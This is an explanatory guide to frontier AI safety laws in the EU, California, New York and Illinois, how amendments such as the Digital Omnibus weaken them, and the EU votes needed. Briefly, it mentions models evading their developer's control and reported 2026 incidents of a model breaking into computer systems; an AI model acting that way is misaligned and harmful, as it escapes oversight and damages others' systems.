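# How to judge which political coalitions could weaken frontier AI safety laws

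## Which frontier AI safety rules are binding now

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model is the trained core of an AI product, a very large set of numbers called weights that a developer adjusts until the software can write, program or answer questions. General-purpose models include OpenAI's GPT series, Google's Gemini and the models of the French company Mistral. Few companies work at the frontier, and lawmakers have singled them out because they fear very large harms, such as mass casualties or billions of dollars in damage. Where the frontier begins is a matter of choice. Michelle Lopes Maldonado argues in the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) that a wide definition brings needless rules to fairly harmless models. A narrow definition can leave dangerous models out.

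Frontier developers made safety promises before any law required them to. A typical company policy names the dangerous abilities the company will test for, such as help with building a biological weapon, and the precautions it will take if a test finds them. The company can rewrite such a policy whenever it likes. Binding duties come from laws that the company cannot change, and a public authority can penalise the company for breaking them. The American state laws blur this distinction because they require a developer to write, publish and follow its own safety policy, so the developer chooses the content and the state enforces it.

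As of early December 2026, frontier AI safety rules are in force in the European Union and California. New York and Illinois have passed laws that start to apply on 1 January 2027. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also imposes safety duties for AI systems trained with more than a set amount of computing.

### The EU's rules for systemic-risk models

The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, mostly regulates uses of AI. It bans some practices, such as social scoring, and puts heavy requirements on "high-risk" uses. The European Commission's outline of the law, *AI Act*, lists recruitment software and credit scoring among these. Lawmakers added a chapter on general-purpose models while negotiating over the original 2021 proposal, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. That chapter has applied since 2 August 2025, while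 a 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028.

Under the EU AI Act, every developer of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training. It must also keep technical documentation, unless the model is free and open-source and poses no systemic risk. The heavier duties apply only to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model is in this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because this cannot be measured directly, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps).

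A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks. The developer may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on criteria that include its abilities and number of users, and can adjust the threshold as the technology changes.

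Under Article 55, the developer has four duties. It must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. It must assess and reduce systemic risks. It must protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and intrusion. It must also track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models.

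It is unclear how much the incident-reporting duty covers. The Act defines a serious incident by its outcome: a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. The duty may not cover a model that breaks into a computer system without causing one of these outcomes. LawAI, a legal research institute, describes two cases from 2026 in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. OpenAI did not report a May incident involving RubyGems, a public library of Ruby code, and has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI suggests that uncertainty about the duty's scope may be part of the reason, and favours interpreting the duty according to its purpose.

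The Act states these duties in a few lines, and the details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. A developer that signs the code's safety and security chapter commits to write a safety framework, to decide in advance what level of risk it would not accept, and to send the AI Office a report on each systemic-risk model by the time the model reaches the market. The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code sets deadlines of two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

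Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined in July 2025. A developer that doesn't sign must still meet the duties in the Act, but has to find its own way of showing that it does. Only harmonised standards, the technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, create a legal presumption that a developer complies, so signing the code does not. As of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any such standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament briefing. The most detailed measure of compliance with the EU's frontier duties is therefore the code, which is not itself law, and anyone who wanted lighter duties could start by weakening it without amending the Act.

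The Commission gained the power to impose fines under the model chapter on 2 August 2026, a year after the chapter took effect. It can now also demand documents, evaluate a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported for the technology news site The Next Web that these powers cover any company offering a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, and that refusing a request for information can itself lead to a fine. Only the Commission, not national authorities, can enforce the model chapter, so its willingness to do so matters as much as the text.

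### The state laws in California, New York and Illinois

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's comparison, finds that the main definitions in the three American laws are materially identical. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. That threshold is ten times the EU's, so EU rules can cover a model that the state laws do not. The heavier obligations apply to "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

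All three laws target "catastrophic risk", meaning the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce this risk. Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model and report critical safety incidents to the state.

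The first of these laws was California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. Besides the common core, it protects whistleblowers and provides for a public computing cluster (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* finds that much of the law codifies what big companies already claim to do, so the new burden on them is modest, partly by design. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, describes a law that leaves risk management to the companies, which hold most of the expertise, and gives government the means to check their claims and gather evidence for later rules. The legislature expected to return to the subject, and its findings mention that models from smaller companies may one day need legislation too (Emerging Technology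 Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025).

New York rewrote its law before any developer had to obey it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 but objected in a memorandum that its broad obligations lacked specificity. On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Formally, the legislature repealed the entire first version and replaced it with a new article (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). The final law has no independent audits or whistleblower protections, and its fines are lower than in the original proposal, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The state's Department of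 Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers, writes the detailed rules and has enforcement powers.

Illinois went further than either. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* in July 2026, and it is the only state law that makes large developers hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the findings. Large developers must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, by default every three months. The Act requires a developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The developer may change that framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the duty can become lighter without a vote in the legislature. A developer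 may instead comply with federal rules if the state's emergency management agency has found them equivalent.

| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Normal deadline for reporting incidents | "Without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
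| Yearly independent audit | No | No | No | Yes |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The bottom row shows the maximum fines. For a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the EU maximum is $600 million, while no state can seek more than $3 million per violation. Judging by fines alone, a large developer has much more to gain from weaker rules in the EU than in California, New York or Illinois.

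*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, compares the three state laws and approves of their starting point, mandatory transparency, arguing that detailed rules cannot keep pace with the technology. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, also reports signs of a consensus around published safety frameworks, but adds that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI. Whether Congress could override the state laws is a separate question from whether the states themselves would back away from them.

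### Who makes and changes EU law

The European Commission proposes EU laws and also enforces the AI Act's model chapter. A proposal becomes law only if both the Council and the European Parliament agree to it. Ministers from the 27 national governments vote in the Council, and EU citizens elect the Parliament's 720 members every five years, next in 2029. Amendments to the AI Act go through the same process.

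Members of the Parliament sit in political groups, which are alliances of national parties, though some members belong to no group. The Left is the furthest left and includes France Unbowed. The Greens/European Free Alliance come next, followed by the Socialists and Democrats, the main centre-left group. Renew Europe, in the centre, brings together liberal parties such as French president Emmanuel Macron's. The European People's Party, on the centre-right, is the largest group and includes Germany's Christian Democrats. The European Conservatives and Reformists, who include Giorgia Meloni's Brothers of Italy, are to its right, followed by the Patriots for Europe, who include Marine Le Pen's National Rally. Europe of Sovereign Nations is the furthest right, and its main party is Alternative for Germany.

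The European People's Party is a pivotal group, meaning that its choice of partners determines which majority forms. To pass a law, it can form a centrist majority with the Socialists and Democrats and Renew, sometimes joined by the Greens, or a right-wing majority with the groups to its right.

Outsiders can see how members voted when the Parliament holds a roll-call vote, because it publishes each member's choice by name. The final vote on a law is always a roll call. Votes on individual amendments often are too, since a political group can request one. But members also vote on amendments by show of hands, which leaves no record of who voted how, so a coalition that defeats a safety amendment this way is hard to identify.

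### How to judge whether the rules will last

The question is when rules like these get weaker after a legislature has adopted them. Weakening means any change in law, timing or enforcement that leaves a developer with less to do, or with less risk in not doing it. It is not a synonym for harm. Hochul's case for rewriting the New York law was that its obligations were too vague to follow, and some amendments do repair bad rules. A judgement about a particular rule and a particular set of parties takes five steps:

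1. Classify the change. A delay, a narrower definition and a repeal do different things to a developer's obligations, and some proposals that go by the name of simplification take nothing away.
2. Find the procedure. Rewriting the AI Act needs the Parliament and the Council, while moving the computing threshold or going easy on enforcement begins with the Commission.
3. Count the votes, using what members and governments have done before in preference to what they have announced.
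4. Compare past cases. Frontier duties are too young to have much of a record, but environmental law has been through several rounds of cutting back, and some of it survived.
5. Weigh the incentives. Parties with the numbers to weaken a rule may still leave it alone if voters would punish them for it, or if the companies concerned have already paid to comply and would rather their competitors did too.

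## Deciding whether a change weakens a rule

Political scientists use the term policy dismantling for governments cutting back their own laws. In *Dismantling Public Policy*, Bauer, Jordan and colleagues (2012) define it as the cutting, reduction, diminution or complete removal of existing policies, an idea they developed using cases from social and environmental policy. A government can dismantle policy in four ways: by having fewer policies, by using fewer instruments within a policy (such as reporting duties or fines), by lowering an instrument's intensity (its strictness or reach), or by shrinking the capacity of the authorities that carry out the policy.

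Hypothetical changes to frontier AI laws can illustrate each kind. If California repealed SB 53, the state would have one fewer policy. If Illinois dropped the yearly audit, its law would lose an instrument. If New York gave developers 15 days to report an incident instead of the current 72 hours, the instrument would remain but at a lower intensity. If the Commission halved the AI Office's staff, every duty in the AI Act would remain, but fewer people would check compliance.

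Counting laws or duties catches the repeal and the missing audit but not the longer deadline or the smaller staff. It also misses changes in wording, since a duty to "ensure" something and a duty to "support" it each count as one duty, but a company can satisfy the second with much less effort. *Regulation and its metrics* compares several ways of measuring EU regulation, including one that scores rules by how binding and precise they are and how much they delegate.

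"Dismantling" is narrower than "deregulation" in everyday use. A parliament that votes down a new AI law has not dismantled policy, because it has not reduced any existing policy.

### Four ways to go about it

Michael Bauer and Christoph Knill, who wrote the book's analytical framework, sort dismantling into four strategies, based on whether politicians deliberately decided to cut and whether they want people to notice. Gravey and Jordan, who apply the scheme to the EU in *Policy dismantling at EU level*, say that politicians who hide their part are avoiding blame and those who display it are claiming credit.

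Dismantling by default happens when a rule stays the same while the world changes, so it involves no decision and attracts little attention. Suppose developers learn to produce today's most dangerous abilities with a tenth of the computing. Their new models would fall below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Without any vote by politicians, the developers of those models would have no obligations under Article 55 unless the Commission lowered the threshold or classified the models individually.

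In dismantling by arena shifting, politicians decide to weaken a policy but do so where fewer people are watching, typically by handing it to another body or level of government. Pollex and Lenschow (2019), in *Many faces of dismantling*, found this kind of hidden change in EU environmental policy, where, after a law was adopted, non-legislative acts altered what it did. A hypothetical AI example would be the Commission accepting a new Code of Practice with fewer tests while the text of Article 55 stayed the same.

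In symbolic dismantling, politicians call for weakening a rule without meaning to do it. In a hypothetical case, a government commissions a report that recommends scrapping the frontier duties, presents it at a press conference and never proposes an amendment. Such a gesture can be hard to tell from a serious attempt that failed, so Gravey and Jordan place attempts on a scale. In the Parliament, the scale runs from a single member calling for cuts, to the rapporteur (the member who leads the work on a law) naming a particular instrument, to a committee backing the rapporteur, to the full Parliament voting in favour. The further an attempt gets on this scale, the less plausible it is that it was only symbolic.

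In active dismantling, a government decides to dismantle a rule and does so openly. New York did this when it repealed and replaced the first RAISE Act, a frontier AI law.

Voting records are good evidence of active dismantling and of some symbolic gestures. They are nearly useless for detecting dismantling by default, which produces no vote, and arena shifting, where the recorded vote may be on a clause that only gives the Commission a new power.

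### A checklist for any amendment

The four forms of dismantling turn into five questions that a reader can put to any amendment, with the old text and the new one side by side:

1. Who is covered? Look at thresholds, definitions, exemptions and the treatment of products already on the market.
2. What must they do? Look at the verbs as well as the number of duties.
3. From when?
4. Who checks, with what powers and what money?
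5. What penalty follows, and how does the law calculate the maximum?

Each point gets a code of weaker, stronger or neutral, based on the definition of weakening. It is best to keep these codes separate because a law can postpone a duty and also raise the fine for breaching it. Whether those changes make the law weaker overall depends on how much weight a person gives to each, which cannot be determined from the text.

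A change has to be compared with the law as it stood the day before, including duties that had not yet taken effect. Otherwise a legislature could remove a law's duties just before they took effect, and the change would not count as weakening it.

Some changes, such as delays, are hard to code. A delay leaves the duty itself unchanged, but it still weakens the law because the company has less to do until the new start date. The length of the delay can matter less than how the law treats existing products. If the law exempts products released before the start date, every month of delay adds products that the duty may never cover.

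Raising a threshold weakens a rule's coverage, even when there is a good reason for it. Suppose the EU raised its computing threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations, the figure in the American state laws. The developer of a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would no longer fall under the automatic presumption of systemic risk. Supporters could fairly argue that the category exists for models that match the most advanced ones, and that a model of that size no longer does. The coder should record that argument as a reason for weakening the rule, but still code the change as weaker on coverage.

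Merging duplicate duties is neutral if the remaining duty covers everything the other one did, an equally capable authority checks compliance, and the penalty is no lower. For example, under the 2026 amendment of the AI Act, a high-risk AI system that meets the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The Cyber Resilience Act already contained that rule, so repeating it in the AI Act changed nothing for companies.

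Leaving a regulator unfunded can weaken a rule even though the law's duties, dates and fines stay the same, so the evidence has to come from budgets, staff numbers and cases opened. The rule counts as weaker if the regulator's capacity falls, or if its workload grows and its capacity does not, as when a legislature gives it new tasks without more money.

### What the Digital Omnibus on AI changed

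An omnibus is a single EU law that amends several existing laws and is presented as simplification. The Digital Omnibus on AI amends the AI Act along with EU laws on aviation safety and machinery. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's guide *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply. The quickest way to compare the old and new wording is Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which shows additions to the Act in green and deletions in red.

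The table codes the main changes in the adopted *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) from the point of view of the companies that must comply.

| Change | Code |
|---|---|
| High-risk duties for listed uses, such as recruitment software, start on 2 December 2027, not 2 August 2026 | Weaker |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, not 2 August 2027 | Weaker |
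| AI in machinery moves from the AI Act's requirements to machinery law | Weaker |
| The Commission may limit high-risk duties that other product laws already match | Neutral until used |
| Narrower definition of a "safety component", which decides whether AI in a product is high-risk | Weaker |
| Softer duty to train staff in using AI | Weaker |
| Simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines for smaller firms | Weaker |
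| Providers that judge their system not to be high-risk still register it, with less information | Weaker |
| Systems already on the market get four more months to mark AI-generated content | Weaker, expired on 2 December 2026 |
| Companies may use sensitive personal data to detect bias in more kinds of AI, under safeguards | Weaker on data protection |
| Ban on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | Stronger |
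| Fines for suppliers that do not co-operate with makers of high-risk systems | Stronger |
| Wider supervisory powers for the AI Office over AI systems | Stronger |
| Commission can no longer give a code of practice general validity | Neutral |
| Duties on systemic-risk models | Unchanged |

The delay is sixteen months for the listed uses and twelve for products, but it will last longer for many systems. Under the amended Article 111, the high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market at the start date only if its design later changes significantly. If one unit was sold before that date, the same exemption covers later units of the same type and model. A company that releases a recruitment tool in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design can therefore keep selling it to private employers without ever meeting the requirements. Systems intended for public authorities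 must comply by August 2030 regardless.

Machinery was the hardest point in the negotiations. The AI Act sorts EU product laws into two lists. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products on the first list, such as toys and medical devices. Almost none of the Act applies to products on the second, such as aircraft, so the sector's own law has to take over the requirements. The omnibus moved machinery to the second list. The Commission must now write matching health and safety requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028, and the protection has to be "consistent with" the AI Act. The rules for machinery are still weaker. The provisions the Commission must carry over include quality management and incident reporting but not Article 26, which contains the duties of companies that use high-risk systems. The AI Act's fines also no longer apply.

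*The AI Omnibus*, AlgorithmWatch's summary of a joint analysis by nine civil society organisations, also questions whether these rules belong in machinery law. It argues that machinery law deals with physical safety, while AI in a machine can also set the pace of work or monitor the people beside it.

Another clause allows the Commission to limit particular high-risk requirements for the products that stayed on the first list, where another product law gives equivalent protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. This power is narrower than the one reported when negotiators reached a deal in May. *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* (Koever, 2026), on the German site netzpolitik.org, reported that the Commission would apparently be able to take further AI systems out of the Act without new legislation. The Commission still decides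 what is equivalent, by delegated act, a rule that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt these acts. These are typical conditions for arena shifting, though nothing has been shifted yet.

Of the changes for smaller firms, the change in fines is the easiest to measure. For most companies, the maximum fine for breaching a high-risk duty is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises it was already the lower of the two, and the same now applies to small mid-caps, companies that have outgrown the EU's definition of that category. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million used to risk a fine of €15 million and now risks €3 million.

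The Act's training duty, which it calls AI literacy, binds every company that provides or uses AI systems, including frontier developers. Companies used to have to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they must "take measures to support the development" of that knowledge, but don't have to guarantee a specific level. This duty was weakened even though it had applied since 2 February 2025, whereas most of the postponed duties had never applied.

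The ban on "nudification" tools, which applies from 2 December 2026, adds a new restriction. It followed a scandal at the start of the year in which, according to Koever, users of the chatbot Grok made millions of sexualised deepfakes within days. A provider breaks the ban if it sells a system made for this purpose, or if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result of its system and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. The ban therefore also puts new requirements on developers of general image generators.

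The AI Office gained powers over AI systems, the finished products built on models. It alone now supervises a system when the same company or corporate group made the underlying general-purpose model, with exceptions for areas such as policing and critical infrastructure. It also supervises AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. It can enter business premises, examine data, order access to a system and impose daily penalties. One drawback of making the Office exclusively responsible is that a national authority that suspects a breach can only ask it to investigate, and the Office has four months to say whether it will act or why it won't. The omnibus also includes a commitment to give the Office "adequate resources", but it specifies no sum and leaves the EU's budget procedure unchanged.

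The amendments don't change the duties on systemic-risk models. They skip Articles 51 to 55, which include the computing threshold (Article 51), the notification rule (Article 52) and the four duties (Article 55). They also don't amend the Commission's powers over model developers (Articles 88 to 94) or the fines for those developers (Article 101). The start date of the model chapter stays the same.

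The nearest change is in Article 56, on codes of practice. The omnibus removes the Commission's option to approve a code through a formal legal act that gave it general validity across the EU, on the ground that codes have limited legal effect. The Commission still has to assess whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and publish the result, but the AI Board, which represents the member states, now only advises on that assessment instead of sharing responsibility for it. These changes don't reduce what any developer has to do, but the Commission would no longer need to persuade the Board if it wanted to accept a lighter code.

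### The dispute over its merits

Supporters of the omnibus compare it with what would otherwise have happened in August 2026. The European Parliament presented the postponement as a way to prevent legal uncertainty while keeping the Act's main provisions. In the law's preamble, legislators explain that the technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities and testing arrangements. On this view, without a delay, companies would have had to meet requirements that nobody had spelled out, supervised by authorities that in some countries did not yet exist.

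Laura Caroli, who worked on the AI Act in the Parliament, accepts only part of this. In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, written about the Commission's proposal, she points out that standards are voluntary and that companies can show compliance in other ways. She argues that the member states' delays mattered more, because the law cannot do without their enforcement. If she is right, the case for postponing is stronger in one respect, since rules without an enforcer do little. It is also more awkward, because the governments that approved the postponement in the Council included those whose delays had caused it.

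The opposing view is that the EU gave in to pressure. AlgorithmWatch and its partners compare the omnibus with the Act as adopted, and against that baseline they are right that most of the changes loosen the rules. They also criticise the lack of a proper impact assessment. According to an analysis on the European law site Jean Monnet Saar, the Commission collected "pain points" from stakeholders in workshops and wrote technical amendments to address them. That is good evidence of whose complaints set the agenda, but it doesn't show that the complaints were unfounded.

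Industry did not get everything it wanted. Legislators rejected the Commission's proposal to abolish the registration duty for systems that providers judge not to be high-risk. They also replaced its proposed delay, which depended on when standards were ready, with fixed dates. Stan (2026) reported in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that businesses consider the wider deregulation drive too slow. Such mixed outcomes are not unusual for the EU. Gravey and Jordan's study of environmental law, *Does the European Union have a reverse gear* (2016), found that many of the policies politicians had targeted stayed the same and some expanded.

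For frontier AI, the critics' most important argument is about precedent. AlgorithmWatch warns that if the EU reopens a law before it applies, powerful companies can treat implementation as a second chance to weaken rules they dislike. The softening of the training duty, which was already in force, suggests that rules that already apply are also at risk. The parallel with Article 55 is limited, because the training duty was vague and fell on thousands of small firms with a plausible complaint about cost, while Article 55 falls on a handful of very large firms.

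Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the AI Act overregulates, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), apart from the nudification ban, which she praises. She argues that the Act is badly designed because it applies one set of standards to fields as different as healthcare and policing, and because too few bodies are qualified to assess products under several laws at once. She adds that a company that could not comply in 2026 because a standard was missing may still be waiting for that standard when the new deadline comes. Her criticism of the design is persuasive, but the delay itself is more than cosmetic, because many systems will reach the market in time to escape the high-risk requirements.

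One of her examples is the computing threshold in Article 51. She argues that only a few frontier developers can tell with any confidence whether a model has crossed it. The omnibus did not address this problem, and a reform that did would have to reopen the part of the Act that contains the frontier duties. Such a reform could introduce a clearer test that covered either more models or fewer.

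## Finding the procedure and the votes it needs

Replacing the computing threshold with a different kind of test would take a new EU law, but the Commission can raise or lower the number alone. The new figure stands unless the Parliament or the Council has enough votes to block it. Two changes that relieve a developer of the same work can therefore have very different chances of taking effect, so it makes sense to identify the procedure before counting votes.

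An EU frontier duty can become lighter by five routes. The majorities in the table come from the EU treaties.

| Route | Who starts it | Votes it needs | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New law | Commission | Parliament: more votes for than against. Council: 15 states with 65% of the population | A majority of those voting in the Parliament, a blocking minority in the Council, or the Commission by withdrawing the proposal |
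| Delegated act, for example on the computing threshold | Commission | None | 361 members of the Parliament, or 20 states with 65% of the population |
| Revised Code of Practice | AI Office, with outside experts and companies | None | Nobody by vote |
| New guidelines | Commission | None | Nobody by vote, though the EU's court can reject the Commission's reading |
| Slow or thin enforcement | Commission | None | Nobody directly; the Parliament and the Council control the budget |

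### Passing a new law

Only the legislative procedure can amend the AI Act, apart from a few parts that the Commission may adapt itself (European Commission, 2025). Only the Commission can start that procedure. The Parliament and the Council can each ask for a proposal, but the Commission may refuse if it gives reasons. It can also withdraw a proposal, as it did in 2025 with the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people sue over harm from AI. So neither a right-wing majority that wanted to delete Article 55 nor a later centrist majority that wanted to restore it could propose the bill itself.

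Once the Commission proposes amending the Act, it has less control over what else changes. The omnibus it proposed in November 2025 contained no ban on nudification tools, but legislators added one after the Grok scandal. A future bill amending the Act to simplify, say, the paperwork for medical devices could gain an amendment to Article 55 in the same way, if Parliament and the Council both wanted it and the Commission did not withdraw the bill in response.

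At first reading, the Parliament can approve, amend or reject a proposal by simple majority, meaning more votes for than against. If 310 members vote to narrow Article 55 and 300 vote against, the amendment passes, however many others abstain or are absent. The Parliament's text becomes law if the Council accepts it.

If the Council prefers its own version, the bill goes to a second reading. The Parliament then has three months, or four with an extension, to amend or reject the Council's version. Either takes a majority of all members (361 of 720), not just of those voting. If the Parliament does neither, the Council's version becomes law. For example, if the Council cut the incident-reporting duty and members voted 340 to 300 to restore it, the cut would stand. If the Parliament passes amendments and the Council rejects them, a conciliation committee has six weeks to find a compromise. If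 it fails, the old law stays in place.

Second readings are uncommon because negotiators usually settle the text beforehand in trilogues, closed meetings between the Parliament's negotiators, the government that holds the Council's rotating presidency, and the Commission. They reached a deal on the omnibus on 7 May 2026, and the member states' ambassadors confirmed it on 13 May. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026) reports that the ambassadors also authorised the presidency to write to the Parliament. Such a letter promises that the Council will adopt the text if the Parliament passes it unaltered. Two committees then backed the deal by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on 'digital omnibus' gets green light* (2026). The full Parliament approved it on 16 June.

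After such a letter, members vote on the text as a package. Someone who dislikes one clause has to vote down everything else too, or reopen talks with 27 governments. The earlier vote on the Parliament's negotiating position is therefore the best evidence of what a majority wants, because amendments can still pass or fail separately.

The Parliament can also shorten its own stage with an urgent procedure. The Commission, the Council, a committee or a political group may ask for it, and the full Parliament grants it by simple majority. A bill can then go to a final vote without the usual committee report. In April 2025 the Parliament granted urgency to a bill postponing companies' sustainability duties and passed it two days later. Urgency doesn't change the majority a bill needs, but it removes most of the time outsiders have to work out what a clause does. The Council can also waive the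 separate eight-week period that gives national parliaments time to examine a proposal, as it did in June 2026 for a regulation on exports of household waste.

### Counting governments in the Council

The Council decides by qualified majority, which requires votes in favour from at least 55 per cent of member states (15 of the 27) representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. An abstention counts towards neither threshold, so it has the same effect as a vote against.

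Opponents can stop a bill in two ways. Any thirteen states can block it, whatever their size, because they leave only 14 in favour. A smaller group forms a blocking minority if it has at least four members and more than 35 per cent of the population. The minimum of four prevents three large countries from blocking a bill that all the others support.

Suppose the Commission proposed to drop the incident-reporting duty and some governments wanted to keep it. The official 2026 shares below come from the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427 amending the Council's Rules of Procedure* (2025). The last row is a real vote on a farming law, and the other groupings only illustrate the arithmetic. None of them shows what these governments think of frontier AI.

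| Against or abstaining | States | Share of population | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Italy | 3 | 46.84% | Passes |
| Germany, France, Italy, Malta | 4 | 46.97% | Blocked |
| Italy, Spain, Poland, Belgium | 4 | 34.97% | Passes |
| Italy, Spain, Poland, Netherlands | 4 | 36.36% | Blocked |
| The 13 smallest states | 13 | 9.57% | Blocked |
| Germany, Netherlands, Sweden, Denmark, Latvia, Estonia | 6 | 26.86% | Passed, June 2026 |

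Italy, Spain, Poland and Belgium together fall about 150,000 people short of the 35 per cent of the EU's 452 million people that a blocking minority needs, and adding Malta would close the gap. Germany alone supplies more than half of the 35 per cent. A blocking minority without Germany is possible, but it needs most of the other large states, so it usually makes sense to establish Germany's position first. A blocking minority can also keep a weakened law weak, because four governments with 36 per cent of the population can stop a bill that restores a duty as easily as one that removes it.

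### The vote of 29 June 2026

No government voted against the omnibus or abstained when the Council adopted it. The Council of the European Union's *Draft Minutes* (2026) list no dissenters on the omnibus, although they list some for two other laws that ministers adopted the same day, one on farm markets and one on scrapped vehicles. Ambassadors had cleared the omnibus five days earlier, and the ministers for employment, social policy, health and consumer affairs approved it as part of a list of items adopted without debate.

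A unanimous vote can hide reluctance, which governments may express in statements attached to the minutes. Belgium made its agreement "contingent on" the nudification ban and regretted the extra time allowed for labelling AI-generated content. Greece recorded "strong dissatisfaction" with the same delay. Both still voted for the law. Together they have only 4.93 per cent of the EU's population, so voting against it would have achieved little, and Belgium would have risked losing a ban it wanted.

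The vote is good evidence that no government was willing to fight for the original dates of the high-risk rules, but we can infer little from it about the frontier duties, because the omnibus did not change them.

### Moving the threshold by delegated act

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary "to reflect the state of the art". The consolidated text of July 2026, in the European Commission's *Article 51*, still has the original figure of 10²⁵ operations. The Commission has also mentioned adding further thresholds. It would make either change by delegated act.

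Under Article 97, as the European Parliament and Council amended it in 2026, a delegated act takes effect unless one of the two institutions objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. An objection takes 361 members in the Parliament or, in the Council, 20 of the 27 states with 65 per cent of the population. The Council needs 20 states instead of the usual 15 because it is not voting on a Commission proposal. Four governments with 36 per cent of the population could block a bill raising the threshold to 10²⁶, but they could not block a delegated act that did the same thing without sixteen more states and almost twice the population. In the Parliament, an objection with 340 votes would fail even if only 200 members supported the Commission. The Commission could therefore use a delegated act to make a change that would fail as a law, whether it wanted the threshold to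 cover fewer models or more.

The Commission can change which models carry the heavier duties but not the duties themselves, because the list of delegated powers in Article 97 does not include Article 55. Raising the threshold would remove only the automatic presumption that a model belongs in the category. A model as capable as the most advanced ones would still belong there, but the Commission could no longer rely on a count of operations and might have to argue each case. Because Article 51 ties changes to the state of the art, a court could strike down an increase justified only by the competitiveness of European firms.

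The Parliament or the Council can revoke the power, with the same majorities as for an objection. The current grant runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless either one opposes renewal at least three months before it ends. That puts the deadline around 1 May 2029, shortly before the next European election, so the decision falls to the present Parliament.

The Commission clearly values such powers. The deadline for using the omnibus clause on overlaps with product law is August 2027, and in its statement in the June minutes the Commission said it was "deeply concerned" that this would turn a continuing power into a "one-time exercise". Its concern is reasonable, since new product laws will create new overlaps after 2027. But the deadline is still a safeguard, because it confines the exemptions to a period when people will be watching for them.

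### The code, the guidelines and the review

Revising the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires no vote. Under the AI Act, the AI Office is to encourage and facilitate reviews of the code, in which companies and independent experts take part. The Commission decides whether the result is adequate, and the Parliament has no right to object. Companies have some leverage because a developer can threaten to leave the code if a new version is too demanding, though Article 55 of the Act would still bind that developer.

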